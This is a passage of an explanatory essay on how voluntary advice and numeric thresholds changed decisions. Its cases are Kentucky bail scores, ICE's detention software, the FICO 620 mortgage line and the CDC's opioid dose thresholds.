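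The effect may also have been temporary. The Intercept reports that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Albright's data end in June 2013, just before Kentucky replaced its scoring system, so they can't show whether judges were returning to old habits or responding to the new system.

A 2019 study cited by The Intercept found that judges were more likely to override a moderate score and require cash bail when the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson, a researcher who has studied the Kentucky law, told The Intercept that judges read "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones. Two defendants with the same label and recommendation can therefore have different chances of going home.

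Bushway and colleagues report no sign that race affected how Maryland judges responded to mistaken ranges. The one exception in their figures is violent cases, where each month wrongly left out of the recommendation cut the sentence by about 30 days for men who were not Black and about 21 days for Black men. This is the only one of six such comparisons to show a clear difference, so it could be due to chance.

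### An immigration tool that stopped recommending release

U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software to advise its officers on whether to detain or release noncitizens in its custody. Until June 5, 2017, the software could recommend release or detention, or refer the case to a supervisor. After that date it never recommended release, no matter how low a person's risk was.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) compared decisions just before and just after the change. Releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. The software still allowed officers to release the same people as before.

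Before the change, officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Hausman found that after the change they overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, even though the software now recommended detention for many more people. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the recommendation.

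Besides deleting one option, ICE made the software refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. After the update, more than nine in ten cases came with a recommendation to detain. The calculation of flight risk also changed. Hausman can't say how much of the fall in releases is due to the new scores and how much to the new recommendations, so this case is weaker evidence than Kentucky's about the effect of a recommendation alone.

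*Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), a court filing, uses records from ICE's New York office to show how officials treated the people whom the tool rated safest. Hausman, a former American Civil Liberties Union lawyer, analyzed the records as an expert for the New York Civil Liberties Union. Before June 2017, the tool recommended release for 69% of people with both a low flight risk and a low risk to public safety. Officials released 40% of them outright and set bond for another 7%. From then until September 2019, officials released 9 of 322 such people and set bond for 3.

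Yet in 2018, after the change, the software recommended detention for only 19 of these 163 low-risk people and referred the other 144 to a supervisor. Officials detained all but five of the 163, including at least 139 of those referred. In the referred cases, they can't have been following a recommendation to detain. Perhaps supervisors were no longer willing to release anyone without the software's backing, or they may have understood from other sources that ICE now wanted people detained.

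Earlier data from the New York office make it harder to attribute the rise in detention entirely to the 2017 change. The share of people detained without bond had already risen from 60% in 2014 to 92% in 2015. The software stopped recommending bond in February 2015, and bond decisions fell from 14% to 2% of the total. But releases also fell, from 26% to 6%, even though the software could still recommend release. The office made only half as many decisions in 2015 as in 2014, so it was probably dealing with a different mix of people.

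Comparing decisions just before and just after June 5 avoids most of this problem, because a gradual shift in policy or in who was arrested would not cause a sudden drop on one day. The comparison does not rule out a new instruction to officers on the same day, which would also cause a sudden drop.

ICE may also have edited its software to match what officers were already doing. Koulish (2019) examined 1.4 million ICE detention cases from 2012 to 2016 and concluded that officers' preferences explain changes to the tool. If so, a close match between recommendations and decisions is weak evidence of which influenced the other. But such edits can't explain a sudden drop in releases after an update.

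### What each deviation required

| Change in advice | What a deviation required | Where the effect was clearest | Direction of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, mistakes of 2001–2004 | No explanation and no review | Drug and violent crimes, but not property crimes | Higher or lower by accident |
| Alabama, 2006 | No penalty, and generally no appeal | Judges of middling severity | Shorter sentences, one of the commission's goals |
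| Alabama, 2013 | An aggravating or mitigating circumstance | The harshest judges | As in 2006, with more legal force |
| Kentucky, 2011 | A few words on the phone | Low and moderate scores, including the most obvious cases | Release without money bail |
| ICE, 2017 | A justification, and a supervisor could overrule the officer | Not broken down by officers' experience | Detention |

Advice can evidently change decisions even when deviating from it has no formal consequences. Maryland judges moved toward wrong numbers even though they didn't have to follow them or explain rejecting them, and Alabama judges shortened their sentences while the guidelines were still voluntary. A wish to avoid paperwork or an appeal can't explain the change in either state.

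Officials do seem to follow advice more closely when departing from it requires formal steps. In Alabama, the harshest judges changed most clearly when they needed an accepted reason to deviate. At ICE, an officer who wanted to release someone had to persuade a supervisor, which is much harder than giving a Kentucky pretrial officer a two-word reason. Hausman knows of no other setting in which officials almost never override a recommendation to detain, and suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain this. Judges have no supervisor who can reverse a bail decision because it departs from a tool's recommendation.

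Having to justify releases in writing was probably a minor obstacle at ICE. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified their decisions in 71% of a sample of releases that went against the tool's recommendation. ICE released only 3% of the people whom the tool recommended detaining. If officers could release people without sufficient justification but rarely did, the risk of being overruled or blamed is a better explanation than the effort of filling in a form.

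### Which explanations fit

If officials fear blame, they should follow harsh advice more closely than lenient advice, because mistaken releases are more visible than mistaken detentions. ICE officers behaved this way, and Kentucky judges rejected most recommendations to release. But officials who prefer detention could show the same pattern without fearing blame. Maryland offers a better test, because chance decided whether the advice was too harsh or too lenient. Judges there did not follow harsh mistakes more closely than lenient ones. In violent cases they followed lenient mistakes more closely, at least when all cases are counted.

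Learning from the number remains a plausible explanation in Maryland. A judge who relies on the worksheet for a crime's usual sentence will be misled when its number is wrong, and this should happen less often with crimes the judge knows well. In Kentucky, learning about the defendant's risk can't explain the increase among people who were obviously low risk, though judges may have learned what the legislature wanted.

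Anchoring could also explain Maryland's drug and violent cases, because judges saw a figure in months before choosing a sentence. It explains the property cases less well, because judges saw a figure there too and apparently resisted it, at least when it was too high. In the sentencing experiments, by contrast, experienced judges were as susceptible to anchoring as junior lawyers. Anchoring explains little about Kentucky or ICE, where the advice was to release or detain someone and contained no number to adjust from.

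The effort of reviewing a case might explain why Maryland judges relied more on the worksheet for violent crimes, which are rarer and more complicated to score. If so, they should also have relied on it more after guilty pleas, which tend to receive less scrutiny. Bushway and colleagues found no such pattern. After pleas, judges followed wrong ranges slightly less in drug cases, and in violent cases they followed mistakenly low ranges less and mistakenly high ones a little more. In Kentucky, judges had only a few minutes for each decision both before and after the law, so a lack of time can't by itself explain why they changed. Having so little time may have made them more willing to accept an answer once the legislature supplied one.

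Respect for whoever issues the advice is harder to rule out than any of these explanations. Kentucky's legislature and ICE's management both used a recommendation to show what they wanted, and the people who received it may have complied for that reason alone. Hausman regards the ICE update as a policy change made through software. Kentucky's recommendation was in a public statute, which voters and defense lawyers could read and dispute. Hausman argues that agencies should be equally open when they change policy by editing a tool.

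## Credit scores and the 620 line in mortgage lending

American mortgage lenders received their recommendation from the companies that bought their loans, whereas Kentucky judges received theirs from a legislature and immigration officers from an employer. In the 1990s, the loan buyers singled out a credit score of 620 but told lenders that it was not a minimum. It later became one, and some lenders still use it even though the largest buyers have dropped it.

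### What a FICO score predicts

The FICO score is named after the Fair Isaac Corporation, which licenses the scoring software to the three main American credit bureaus, TransUnion, Experian and Equifax. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) explains that the score ranks people by how likely they are to have a credit problem in the next two years, anything from one missed payment to bankruptcy. Nearly all scores lie between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk.

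The software uses a person's credit record, including how much they owe and what kinds of loans they have. It leaves out income and assets, so a well-paid surgeon who forgets to pay bills can score lower than a cashier who pays on time. A lender needs other information to judge whether someone can afford a particular house.

Risk falls gradually as scores rise, and nothing special happens to borrowers at 620.

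### The 1995 letter

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, who can then use the money to make new loans. In 1995 Fannie Mae told lenders that borrowers with credit scores of 620 or less were a very small share of all borrowers but accounted for about half of eventual defaults.

Even if borrowers with low scores account for a disproportionate share of defaults, a lender needn't refuse them all. Suppose 40 of 1,000 borrowers score 620 or less, 20 of the 1,000 default, and half of those defaults come from the low scorers. Then 10 of the 40 low scorers default and the other 30 repay. A lender who could identify those 30 would want to keep lending to them.

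Freddie Mac took this approach in its letter to lenders the same year. Bubb and Kaufman quote the letter's three tiers.

| FICO score | How closely the lender had to look | Advice on whether to lend |
|---|---|---|
| Above 660 | A "basic" review, enough to confirm that the borrower was willing to repay | No warning |
| 620 to 660 | A "comprehensive" review of the whole credit history | No warning |
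| Below 620 | A "particularly detailed" review of the whole credit history | Be cautious, and take the score as a strong sign of unwillingness to repay "unless there are extenuating circumstances" |

Fannie Mae set similar tiers in 1997. Above 660, the lender only had to check that the credit history was complete. Below 620, the underwriter (the employee who assesses the application) could still approve the loan if other facts made up for the score. Fannie Mae added, "We do not specify a minimum FICO Bureau Score."

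Lenders had to follow the middle column of the table, but the right-hand column was only advice. A lender had to examine an applicant with a score of 610 closely but was free to then lend to them. The warning about scores below 620 resembles a presumptive guideline, except that Freddie Mac let lenders decide which circumstances were extenuating.

Some lenders seem to have treated 620 as an absolute threshold almost immediately. In 1996 Avery, Bostic, Calem and Canner wrote in the *Federal Reserve Bulletin* that a lender must pick a cutoff, "such as 620", between acceptable and unacceptable risks, but that offsetting factors would lead lenders to approve some people below it and reject some above it. By 1998 Freddie Mac had "repeatedly advised lenders" not to view 620 as an absolute threshold, presumably because some did. Keys and colleagues later summarized Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's main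 rule of thumb as not lending below 620, which was stricter than the rule either company had written.

### How contracts and software hardened the line

Lenders who sold loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had agreed by contract to follow their guidelines. If an audit found that a lender had skipped the required review, the company that bought the loan could sue or make the lender take it back. It could also stop buying from that lender, as Fannie Mae did with the subprime lender New Century in March 2007. Most lenders depended on these two companies, which between 2003 and 2007 bought about three-quarters of the mortgages that lenders sold within the companies' size limits.

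None of this required a lender to reject anyone. But a detailed review took time and gave an auditor more to find fault with. A lender could avoid both problems by turning the applicant away.

Competition helped make the line the same everywhere, because a buyer with a looser standard than its rival risks getting the loans its rival rejected. Bubb and Kaufman cite a history by Poon, according to which Fannie Mae quickly copied Freddie Mac's thresholds because lenders were sending it loans that Freddie Mac had already turned down.

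From the mid-1990s, most lenders also began using one of two programs, Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter or Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector. A loan officer entered the applicant's score, debts, income and down payment, and the program, which had no "reject" option, recommended "approve" or "refer" ("accept" or "caution" in some versions).

The programs estimated risk smoothly, so one point on the FICO score made little difference to the estimate. But they also applied special rules to certain groups, including people who scored below 620. An applicant with a 620 was therefore noticeably more likely to get "approve" than an otherwise identical applicant with a 619. Bubb and Kaufman learned from Freddie Mac executives in 2009 that the programmers had built the 620 and 660 cutoffs into the software.

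Lenders usually accepted an "approve". They could still reject the applicant, but they had little reason to examine the file. A "refer" started a manual review, in which the lender collected evidence of unusual income or cash reserves, asked about recent financial trouble and sometimes interviewed the applicant in person. The lender could then approve the loan, and Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and private investors commonly bought such loans. But an applicant with a 619 now required much more work from the loan officer.

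The software spread the 620 line to parts of the market where Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought no loans. Lenders used the software for loans they meant to keep and for "jumbo" loans, which were too large for either company to buy. Private investors often required its use.

Until 2008, Fannie Mae had no minimum credit score for the loans it bought, according to Bubb and Kaufman, and the minimum it introduced that year allowed exceptions for some manually reviewed loans. By 2025, Desktop Underwriter required a score of at least 620, or an average of at least 620 if two people applied together, so someone with a 590 could qualify alongside a partner with a 660.

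By then the program used the score only to determine whether a borrower was eligible for a risk assessment, as Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* explains. Since 2000 it had calculated its own risk rating from the applicant's credit report. A score of 610, which in 1995 had been a reason to look at an applicant more closely, now prevented the software from assessing the applicant at all.

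### What happened to loans at 620

Bubb and Kaufman looked for the line in records of about 18 million mortgages made from January 2003 to June 2009. They counted a borrower as defaulting if a payment was at least 61 days late within three years, or within 18 months for loans made in 2008 and 2009. The table gives their estimates of loan numbers as percentages.

| Loans | Extra loans at 620, compared with just below | Default rate just below 620 | Change in default rate at 620 | Change in share of loans sold at 620 |
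|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007, within the size limits | 36% | 23.2% | +3.3 points | −0.6 points |
| 2003–2007, jumbo | 84% | 31.2% | +3.4 points | +2.0 points |
| 2008–2009, all | 45% | 13.4% | +0.7 points (could be chance) | +0.2 points (could be chance) |
| 2008–2009, insured by federal housing and veterans' agencies | 40% | 13.4% | +0.9 points | +0.1 points (could be chance) |

Borrowers with a score of 620 defaulted more often than those with 619, although the higher score should have made them very slightly safer. The review-cost model predicts this result if lenders stop looking closely once an applicant reaches 620.

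The first row also gives a rough idea of whom the line kept out. For every 100 loans just below 620, lenders made about 136 at 620. About 23 of the 100 borrowers defaulted, compared with 36 of the 136. If the applicants on both sides were alike, the line kept 36 people just below it from getting a loan, of whom 13 would have defaulted and 23 would not. These 36 were riskier than the borrowers who did get loans below the line, so lenders weren't turning applicants away at random. Still, nearly two-thirds of them would have avoided default for at least three years. Whether lenders gained by turning them away depends on how much a lender loses on a bad loan and earns on a good one.

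Lenders still lent below the line, making about three-quarters as many ordinary-sized loans just below 620 as at 620, and a little over half as many jumbo loans. Some of the missing borrowers must have failed the closer review, in which case the score only led the lender to look, and the lender learned something by looking. Others may never have had a review. The loan records don't show how many borrowers were in each group, because they leave out rejected applications.

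Two other things may have contributed to the jumps. Borrowers could have waited to apply until they reached 620. Keys and colleagues doubt that many did, because raising a score usually takes three to six months and is hard to do precisely. But among the government-insured loans of 2008 and 2009, Bubb and Kaufman found unusually many with scores of exactly 620 or 660. Leaving out loans at those exact scores removes the jump at 660 but not the one at 620. Lenders also charged about 0.06 percentage points more interest at 620, and other loan terms changed there too. The jump in defaults may therefore reflect riskier loans as well as lighter review.

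The line's effect on lending grew over time. From 1997 to 2000, soon after the letters, only about 6% more loans were made at 620 than just below it. The difference then grew steadily and was largest in 2009 and 2010.

The 620 line may also have changed from a trigger for closer review into a minimum score at some lenders. In 2008 and 2009, lenders made 23% more loans at 660 than just below it, and the default rate rose from 7.1% to 8.9%, as it would if loans at 660 got a lighter review. At 620 they made 45% more loans, but the default rate rose only from 13.4% to 14.1%. If some lenders simply refused to go below 620, there would be fewer loans below the line, but the remaining ones would be no safer. Bubb and Kaufman expected smaller jumps in default for these years because they could follow the loans for only 18 months and house prices had already fallen, but both reasons apply equally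 at 660, so they don't explain the contrast. The timing fits Fannie Mae's introduction of minimum scores in 2008, but this is suggestive at best, since lenders were becoming stricter for many reasons during the financial crisis.

### Investors' rule or lenders' rule

The jump in defaults at 620 became evidence in a dispute about what caused that crisis. Before the crisis, lenders sold many of their mortgages to firms that bundled them into securities for investors, a practice called securitization. A lender that sells a loan may lose little if the borrower defaults, so it may have less reason to check the borrower carefully.

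Keys and colleagues used the 620 line to test this idea. In their account, private investors adopted a credit score of 620 as a rule for buying loans. Lenders knew that a loan to someone with a score of 621 would be easier to sell than one to someone with a 619, so they checked the applicant with the 621 less carefully.

Researchers examined more than a million home-purchase loans made from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had sold to private investors. Among loans with little documentation of the borrower's income, more than twice as many were just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. Those just above 620 defaulted within two years 10–25% more often than average, a difference of half to one percentage point from the average default rate of 5%.

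Fully documented loans had a different line, at 600. Lenders made about twice as many of these loans just above the line as just below it, but the default rate didn't clearly differ between the two groups. Keys and colleagues think this is because the documents contained most of the information that mattered, which left less for a careless lender to miss.

Bubb and Kaufman object that these data include only loans that lenders sold, so they can't show whether a loan at 620 was more likely to be sold. Suppose lenders make 100 loans at 619 and sell 90, then make 140 at 620 and sell 126. The number of sold loans rises by 40%, but the chance of selling a loan is 90% at both scores, so lenders would have no more reason to be careless at 620 than at 619.

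Their own data cover both the loans that lenders sold and those they kept. The share sold barely changed at 620, except for a small rise among jumbo loans (last column of the table above). They also repeated the original method using only the loans that lenders kept. There were 41% more of these at 620, and their default rate was 6.5 points higher. By the reasoning of Keys and colleagues, this would show that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

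In a reply, Keys and colleagues argued that there were two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private investors would buy. They said that only the private investors used 620 as a buying rule, and only for loans with little documentation, and that combining the two markets would hide the rise in the share of loans sold.

Bubb and Kaufman (2011) answer in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* that the markets were not separate. Of the loans within the size limits, 18% had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. Looking only at poorly documented loans is also a problem, because lenders decided how much documentation to ask for and asked for more below 620. Borrowers with little documentation below the line are therefore not comparable with those above it.

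The jumps in loan numbers and defaults also appeared in sets of loans that don't mix the two kinds of buyer, both among loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought and among jumbo loans, which they couldn't buy. The jumps continued after the private market collapsed, when new securities fell from $1,146 billion in 2006 to $58 billion in 2008. If the line had depended on private investors, the jumps should have faded as those investors left.

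The size of the effects is another difficulty for the investor explanation. Using data from one lender, Keys and colleagues estimated that at 620 the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points, from over 90%, while the default rate rose by about 10 percentage points, from about 12%. A lender that already expects to sell nine loans in ten seems unlikely to become so much more careless because it can sell another 1.7 in 100.

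In one test, Keys and colleagues tried to separate the explanations directly. Georgia and New Jersey briefly had strict laws against predatory lending that made investors liable for some of the lender's misconduct and so should have made loans harder to sell. If 620 were only the lenders' own line for deciding whom to check, they argued, the laws should not have affected the jump in loan numbers there. But the jump shrank while the laws were in force and returned soon after the states weakened them.

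The laws also restricted risky loans directly, which weakens this evidence about the effect of loan sales. Georgia, for example, required lenders to have reason to believe that certain borrowers could repay. Bubb and Kaufman also compared each state with its neighbors and found that the share of loans sold did not fall in either state.

The two sides still disagree about some basic facts. Keys and colleagues found no jump in defaults among loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but Bubb and Kaufman found one. They asked for the code behind Keys and colleagues' result, did not receive it and could not explain the difference.

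Bubb and Kaufman have the better case on the origin of the 620 line, because lenders treated 619 and 620 differently even when the chance of selling the loan was the same. The investor explanation would also mean, oddly, that lenders ignored guidance addressed to them in their contracts while private investors, whom it didn't bind, followed it. Some investors may still have had their own buying rule. Bubb and Kaufman claim to have shown only that the jumps at 620 are not evidence that securitization did harm, not that it was harmless.

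On either account, the 620 line changed who got a mortgage, even though its issuers had said it was not a minimum. Lending below it was less attractive either because fewer buyers were willing to take the loans, as Keys and colleagues argue, or because the loans took more work to approve, as Bubb and Kaufman argue.

### After Fannie Mae dropped the minimum

Fannie Mae removed the 620 minimum from Desktop Underwriter for new applications from November 16, 2025. *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (Sichelman, 2025) reports that Freddie Mac had already made a similar change. Lenders still had to obtain applicants' credit scores.

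After the change, Desktop Underwriter still applied a threshold rather than leaving the decision to lenders' judgment. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) describes a new "minimum credit risk standard" based on the program's own assessment of the credit report. This assessment was a better prediction, but applicants could no longer look up the threshold. Bill Pulte, the federal housing regulator, called the change a "small or nothing deal for underwriting" but a big deal for consumers, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*.

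Removing the 620 minimum changed which loans lenders made. Loans to borrowers with scores below 620 rose from less than 0.5% of the value of Fannie Mae's single-family purchases in the second quarter of 2025 to 2% a year later, or about $2 billion of the quarter's roughly $111 billion in purchases. Fannie Mae's *Second Quarter 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026), a report to investors, attributes the rise to the removal of the minimum. Lending below the old minimum was by then close to the amount just above it, since borrowers with scores from 620 to 659 accounted for only 3% of purchases.

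Many lenders had evidently been staying above 620 because the minimum required it. If they had all considered borrowers below 620 too risky, removing the minimum would have made little difference. These loans are still too new to show whether those lenders' judgment was better than the old rule.

Other lenders kept the number, at least for some products. Pennymac, which buys loans from other lenders, issued *Fannie Mae Minimum Credit Score Updates* (2025) two days before the change. It dropped the minimum for standard loans but kept it at 620 for RefiNow, one of Fannie Mae's refinancing programs. Fannie Mae (2022) had removed RefiNow's own 620 minimum in April 2022, more than three and a half years earlier.

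A year after the 2025 change, Rocket Mortgage still listed a minimum credit score of 620 for standard fixed-rate loans, according to Fortune's guide *The 10 Best Conventional Mortgage Lenders* (Flanagan, 2026). Rocket had made the most conventional home-purchase loans of any lender in the guide over the previous three years. HSBC listed 620 for one of its programs for buyers with small down payments, and Citibank published no minimum on the pages Flanagan reviewed.

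Habit is only one possible reason for lenders to keep a minimum score. A lender bears some of the cost and trouble when a borrower defaults, even if it has sold the loan. Credit scores also affected the price Fannie Mae charged and, in some cases, the mortgage insurance a borrower needed. *Fannie Mae Set to Scrap 620 Credit Score Minimum*, an opinion article in The Daily Economy, calls the old minimum arbitrary and says private lenders might keep setting their own minimums.

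Risk alone is a less convincing explanation for Rocket's 620 minimum because the company accepted scores of 600 in a program for people with modest incomes. Buyers in that program put down as little as 1% of the price, and Rocket paid another 2%. Convenience may be part of the explanation. A loan officer can tell a caller in seconds that 610 is below 620, but has to enter a full application to find out whether the caller meets Fannie Mae's new standard.

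Advertised minimums don't show how often lenders make exceptions, and a handful of companies can't represent the whole industry. But little may have changed for an applicant with a score of 610 who calls one of these lenders. The loan officer is probably no freer than before to approve the loan, because 620 is now the lender's own rule.

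## Dose limits and other thresholds in clinical guidelines

In March 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, advised doctors to take extra care when a patient's daily dose of opioid painkillers reached either of two thresholds. Like Freddie Mac's 620 line, the thresholds marked where to look more closely, and the CDC called its advice voluntary. Over the next four years, legislatures, insurers and pharmacies imposed limits, many of them taken from the CDC's advice. Some doctors cut the doses of long-term patients who were doing well. The CDC dropped the higher threshold in 2022, but Medicare's rules for drug plans still included it in 2026.

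### How doctors compare opioid doses

Opioids vary in strength, so doctors compare prescriptions by converting each one to the amount of morphine with roughly the same effect, measured in morphine milligram equivalents (MME). *CDC Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Pain* (Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, 2016) lists a conversion factor for each drug. The factor for oxycodone is 1.5, so a patient who takes 20 milligrams three times a day has a daily dose of 60 × 1.5 = 90 MME. The factor for hydrocodone is 1, so a patient would need 90 milligrams a day to reach the same total.

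The factors for converting opioid doses to morphine milligram equivalents (MME) are only estimates. For methadone, the factor was 4 up to 20 milligrams a day and 8 from 21 to 40. A patient on 20 milligrams therefore had a dose of 80 MME and a patient on 21 had a dose of 168, though one extra milligram doesn't double the danger. Dowell and colleagues told doctors to be particularly careful with methadone conversions, but under a fixed limit of 90 MME, the first patient is below the limit and the second is above it.

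### What the CDC recommended at 50 and 90

The CDC wrote its guideline for primary care clinicians treating adults with pain lasting more than three months, outside of cancer treatment, palliative care and end-of-life care. Before raising a patient's dose to 50 MME a day or more, clinicians should "carefully reassess evidence of individual benefits and risks". They "should avoid increasing dosage to ≥90 MME/day or carefully justify a decision" to do so.

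The wording at 90 resembles a presumptive guideline, since a doctor needed a reason to go higher. But the CDC appointed nobody to receive or judge that reason. Both thresholds also concerned raising a dose. If a patient was already above 90, the CDC advised the doctor to explain the risks and offer to help the patient gradually reduce the dose (taper).

The CDC graded this recommendation "category A, evidence type 3". Category A means that most patients in the group should receive the recommended care, though a busy reader could easily mistake the "A" for a grade of the evidence. The evidence grade is type 3, the second-weakest of four, which means that the true effect might differ substantially from the estimate. The grading system allows a strong recommendation on weak evidence when the benefits seem to greatly outweigh the harms.

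Studies linked higher doses to more overdoses. Compared with patients on less than 20 MME a day, those on 50 to 99 had 1.9 to 4.6 times the risk of an overdose, and those on 100 or more had 2.0 to 8.9 times the risk. But the CDC's expert advisers could not identify a single safe threshold. Dowell, Ragan and colleagues (2022) later pointed out in *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* that researchers had picked the cut points in these studies for their own analyses. Among veterans with chronic pain who died of an opioid overdose, the median prescribed dose was 60 MME, so a limit of 90 would not have changed the prescriptions of at least half of them.

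A separate recommendation for acute pain, such as pain after an injury, was that three days' supply would often be enough and more than seven days would "rarely be needed". The supporting evidence was type 4, the weakest grade.

### How the advice became a set of limits

State legislatures mostly adopted limits on the number of days a prescription could cover. The Network for Public Health Law's *Laws Limiting the Prescribing or Dispensing of Opioids* (2021) counts ten states with enforceable limits on opioid prescriptions in 2016 and 39 by the end of 2019. The most common limit was seven days. Only 14 states limited the dose, at levels from 30 to 120 MME a day. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Report to Congress on Opioid Prescribing Limitations* gives a lower count, at least 33 states with limits by April 2020, probably because it includes only statutes and not regulations.

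The most common limit in state law therefore had the weakest evidence behind it. However, 22 states let practitioners exceed the limit based on professional judgment, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research (2022).

Insurers and government agencies made more use of the dose thresholds.

| Who set the rule | Number | What it took to exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Bureau of Prisons, 2018 | 90 MME a day | Consulting a pain specialist first |
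| Arizona legislature, 2018 | 90 MME a day | An exception, such as cancer care, or a pain specialist's involvement |
| Alabama Medicaid, 2019 | 250 MME a day, then 200, with a plan to reach 90 | An exception, such as cancer or hospice care |
| Medicare drug plans, 2019 | 90 MME a day | A pharmacist's check, usually with the prescriber |
| Medicare drug plans, 2019 | 7 days for patients new to opioids | An exemption or the plan's approval |

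Alabama's Medicaid program, which insures people with low incomes, planned to lower its limit by 50 MME every four months until it reached what it called the CDC recommendation of 90. The CDC had not recommended such a ceiling, and for patients on high doses it advised tapering with their agreement.

A patient who can't pay for a drug without coverage may see little difference between an insurer's limit and a ban on prescribing it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, insists in *A Prescriber's Guide to Medicare Prescription Drug (Part D) Opioid Policies* (2025) that its alerts "are NOT prescribing limits." Pharmacists can enter or request an override for exempt patients. Departing from the threshold takes a phone call or a form, which is little work for one patient but adds up for a doctor with many.

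Many pharmacy chains and states also limited people to supplies of three to seven days, according to Sapiens' *How the Opioid Crackdown Is Hurting Chronic Pain Patients*. A pharmacy could refuse to dispense two weeks of medication even if a doctor had decided that the patient needed it.

Medical boards, which license doctors, had more direct power over them. Ohio's board set a seven-day maximum for an adult's first opioid prescription for acute pain. Alabama's boards required prescribers to check the state's prescription database before prescribing for more than seven days or above 50 MME a day.

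Doctors also feared prosecution. The Drug Enforcement Administration registers everyone who prescribes controlled drugs and investigates those it suspects of prescribing outside "professional practice", a term with no agreed definition. Human Rights Watch's *Not Allowed to Be Compassionate*, a 2018 investigation based on 86 interviews, reports that doctors who knew the guideline was voluntary still treated it as a "red line". Twelve doctors said they had reduced doses without the patient's consent, even for patients who passed every screening test and seemed to benefit from the drugs.

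One of the patients, Maria Higginbotham, had taken opioids since 2004 for a collapsing spine. In March 2018 her pain doctor told her he would cut her dose by 75% to reach 90 MME, so she must have been taking about 360. He told Human Rights Watch that the medication had worked well for her, but that his clinic feared liability for any patient whose dose was above the guideline's number. After he cut the dose by more than a third, she could stand for only a few minutes at a time.

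The CDC had not written the guideline for pain specialists or recommended forced reductions. Higginbotham's doctor had learned nothing new about her. In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, his estimate of her risk stayed the same, but the loss from a mistake above 90 MME had grown, so he changed his decision.

Human Rights Watch did most of its interviews in Tennessee and Washington State and did not try to measure how common such cases were. Tennessee had some of the strictest rules in the country. Nashville Public Radio reported that even there, the new law did not directly cover chronic pain patients, but doctors felt pressure to lower everyone's dose.

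### Limits that came before the guideline

Other bodies set opioid dose thresholds before the CDC did. *The impact of opioid prescribing guidelines on opioid dispensation*, a systematic review, lists a 2007 Washington State guideline with a warning threshold of 120 MME a day. By 2016, Washington required doctors to consult a pain specialist before going above that dose. Since 2010, the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense had advised doctors to reevaluate treatment above 200 MME a day.

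States were also working on their own limits when the guideline appeared, according to Route Fifty's *States Likely to Resist CDC Proposal Easing Opioid Access* (2022). The governor of Massachusetts signed a seven-day limit on March 14, 2016, the day before the CDC published the guideline, though a draft of the guideline had been public since December.

Some of the later limits would probably have existed without the CDC, since overdose deaths had been rising for years and legislators wanted to act. The guideline's clearest contribution was the number 90. Medicare, the prison system and Alabama's Medicaid program all cited the CDC for it, and it was lower than most earlier thresholds.

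### Prescribing before and after 2016

Opioid prescribing was already falling when the CDC issued its guideline. The total amount prescribed began to fall in 2011, and prescriptions per person fell by 13.1% between 2012 and 2015, according to *Vital Signs*, a CDC report. The decline then sped up, from less than 5% a year in that period to about 11% a year between 2017 and 2019. Pharmacies dispensed 59.0 opioid prescriptions per 100 people in 2017 and 46.7 in 2019, according to national figures in *The prescription drug monitoring program in a multifactorial approach*.

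High-dose prescribing also fell faster after the guideline. A 2018 study by Bohnert, Guy and Losby found that prescriptions of 90 MME a day or more were falling by 3.56 per 100,000 people each month before March 2016 and by 8.00 per 100,000 each month afterwards.

The timing suggests that the guideline had an effect, but timing alone can't separate that effect from those of other changes in the same years. Insurers were adding restrictions, and states were passing limits and requiring doctors to check prescription databases. HHS found that most studies of prescribing limits did not even adjust for the decline that was already under way.

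The studies of state laws reviewed in *Opioid Prescribing Patterns After Imposition of Setting-Specific Limits on Prescription Duration* mostly found little change in prescribing. Prescriptions became shorter in Massachusetts after its seven-day limit, but after the same limit in Connecticut, one study found no change and another found a small decline. Across 13 states with various new opioid laws, the changes were small and could have been due to chance. *Association Between State Opioid Prescribing Limits and Duration of Opioid Prescriptions* found that state limits were associated with prescriptions 0.9 days shorter among dentists and surgeons treating Medicare patients.

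In 2014 the median first prescription for acute pain in primary care lasted between four and seven days, depending on the condition. A seven-day limit may therefore have changed little because most doctors were already within it. If so, high compliance with the new laws would have been weak evidence of their influence.

### What happened to patients whose doses fell

*Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis* (Agnoli et al., 2021) covered 113,618 Americans who had taken a stable dose of at least 50 MME a day for a year. Some then had their doses reduced by at least 15%. These patients had 9.3 episodes of overdose or withdrawal per 100 patients per year, compared with 5.5 among patients whose doses had not fallen. Mental health crises, such as suicide attempts and emergency visits for depression, occurred at rates of 7.6 and 3.3 in the same two groups.

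A year earlier, Oliva and colleagues had studied 1.4 million patients in the veterans' health system. They found that deaths from overdose or suicide were more common after patients stopped taking opioids, especially among those who had taken them longest.

These differences don't prove that the reductions caused the harm. A doctor may lower a dose because the patient has started drinking, taking extra pills or showing signs of depression, all of which are dangerous in themselves. Researchers can adjust for a diagnosis in the patient's record but not for a worry that the doctor never wrote down. Agnoli and colleagues also found more crises after faster reductions, which could be because tapering does harm or because doctors taper fastest when they are most alarmed.

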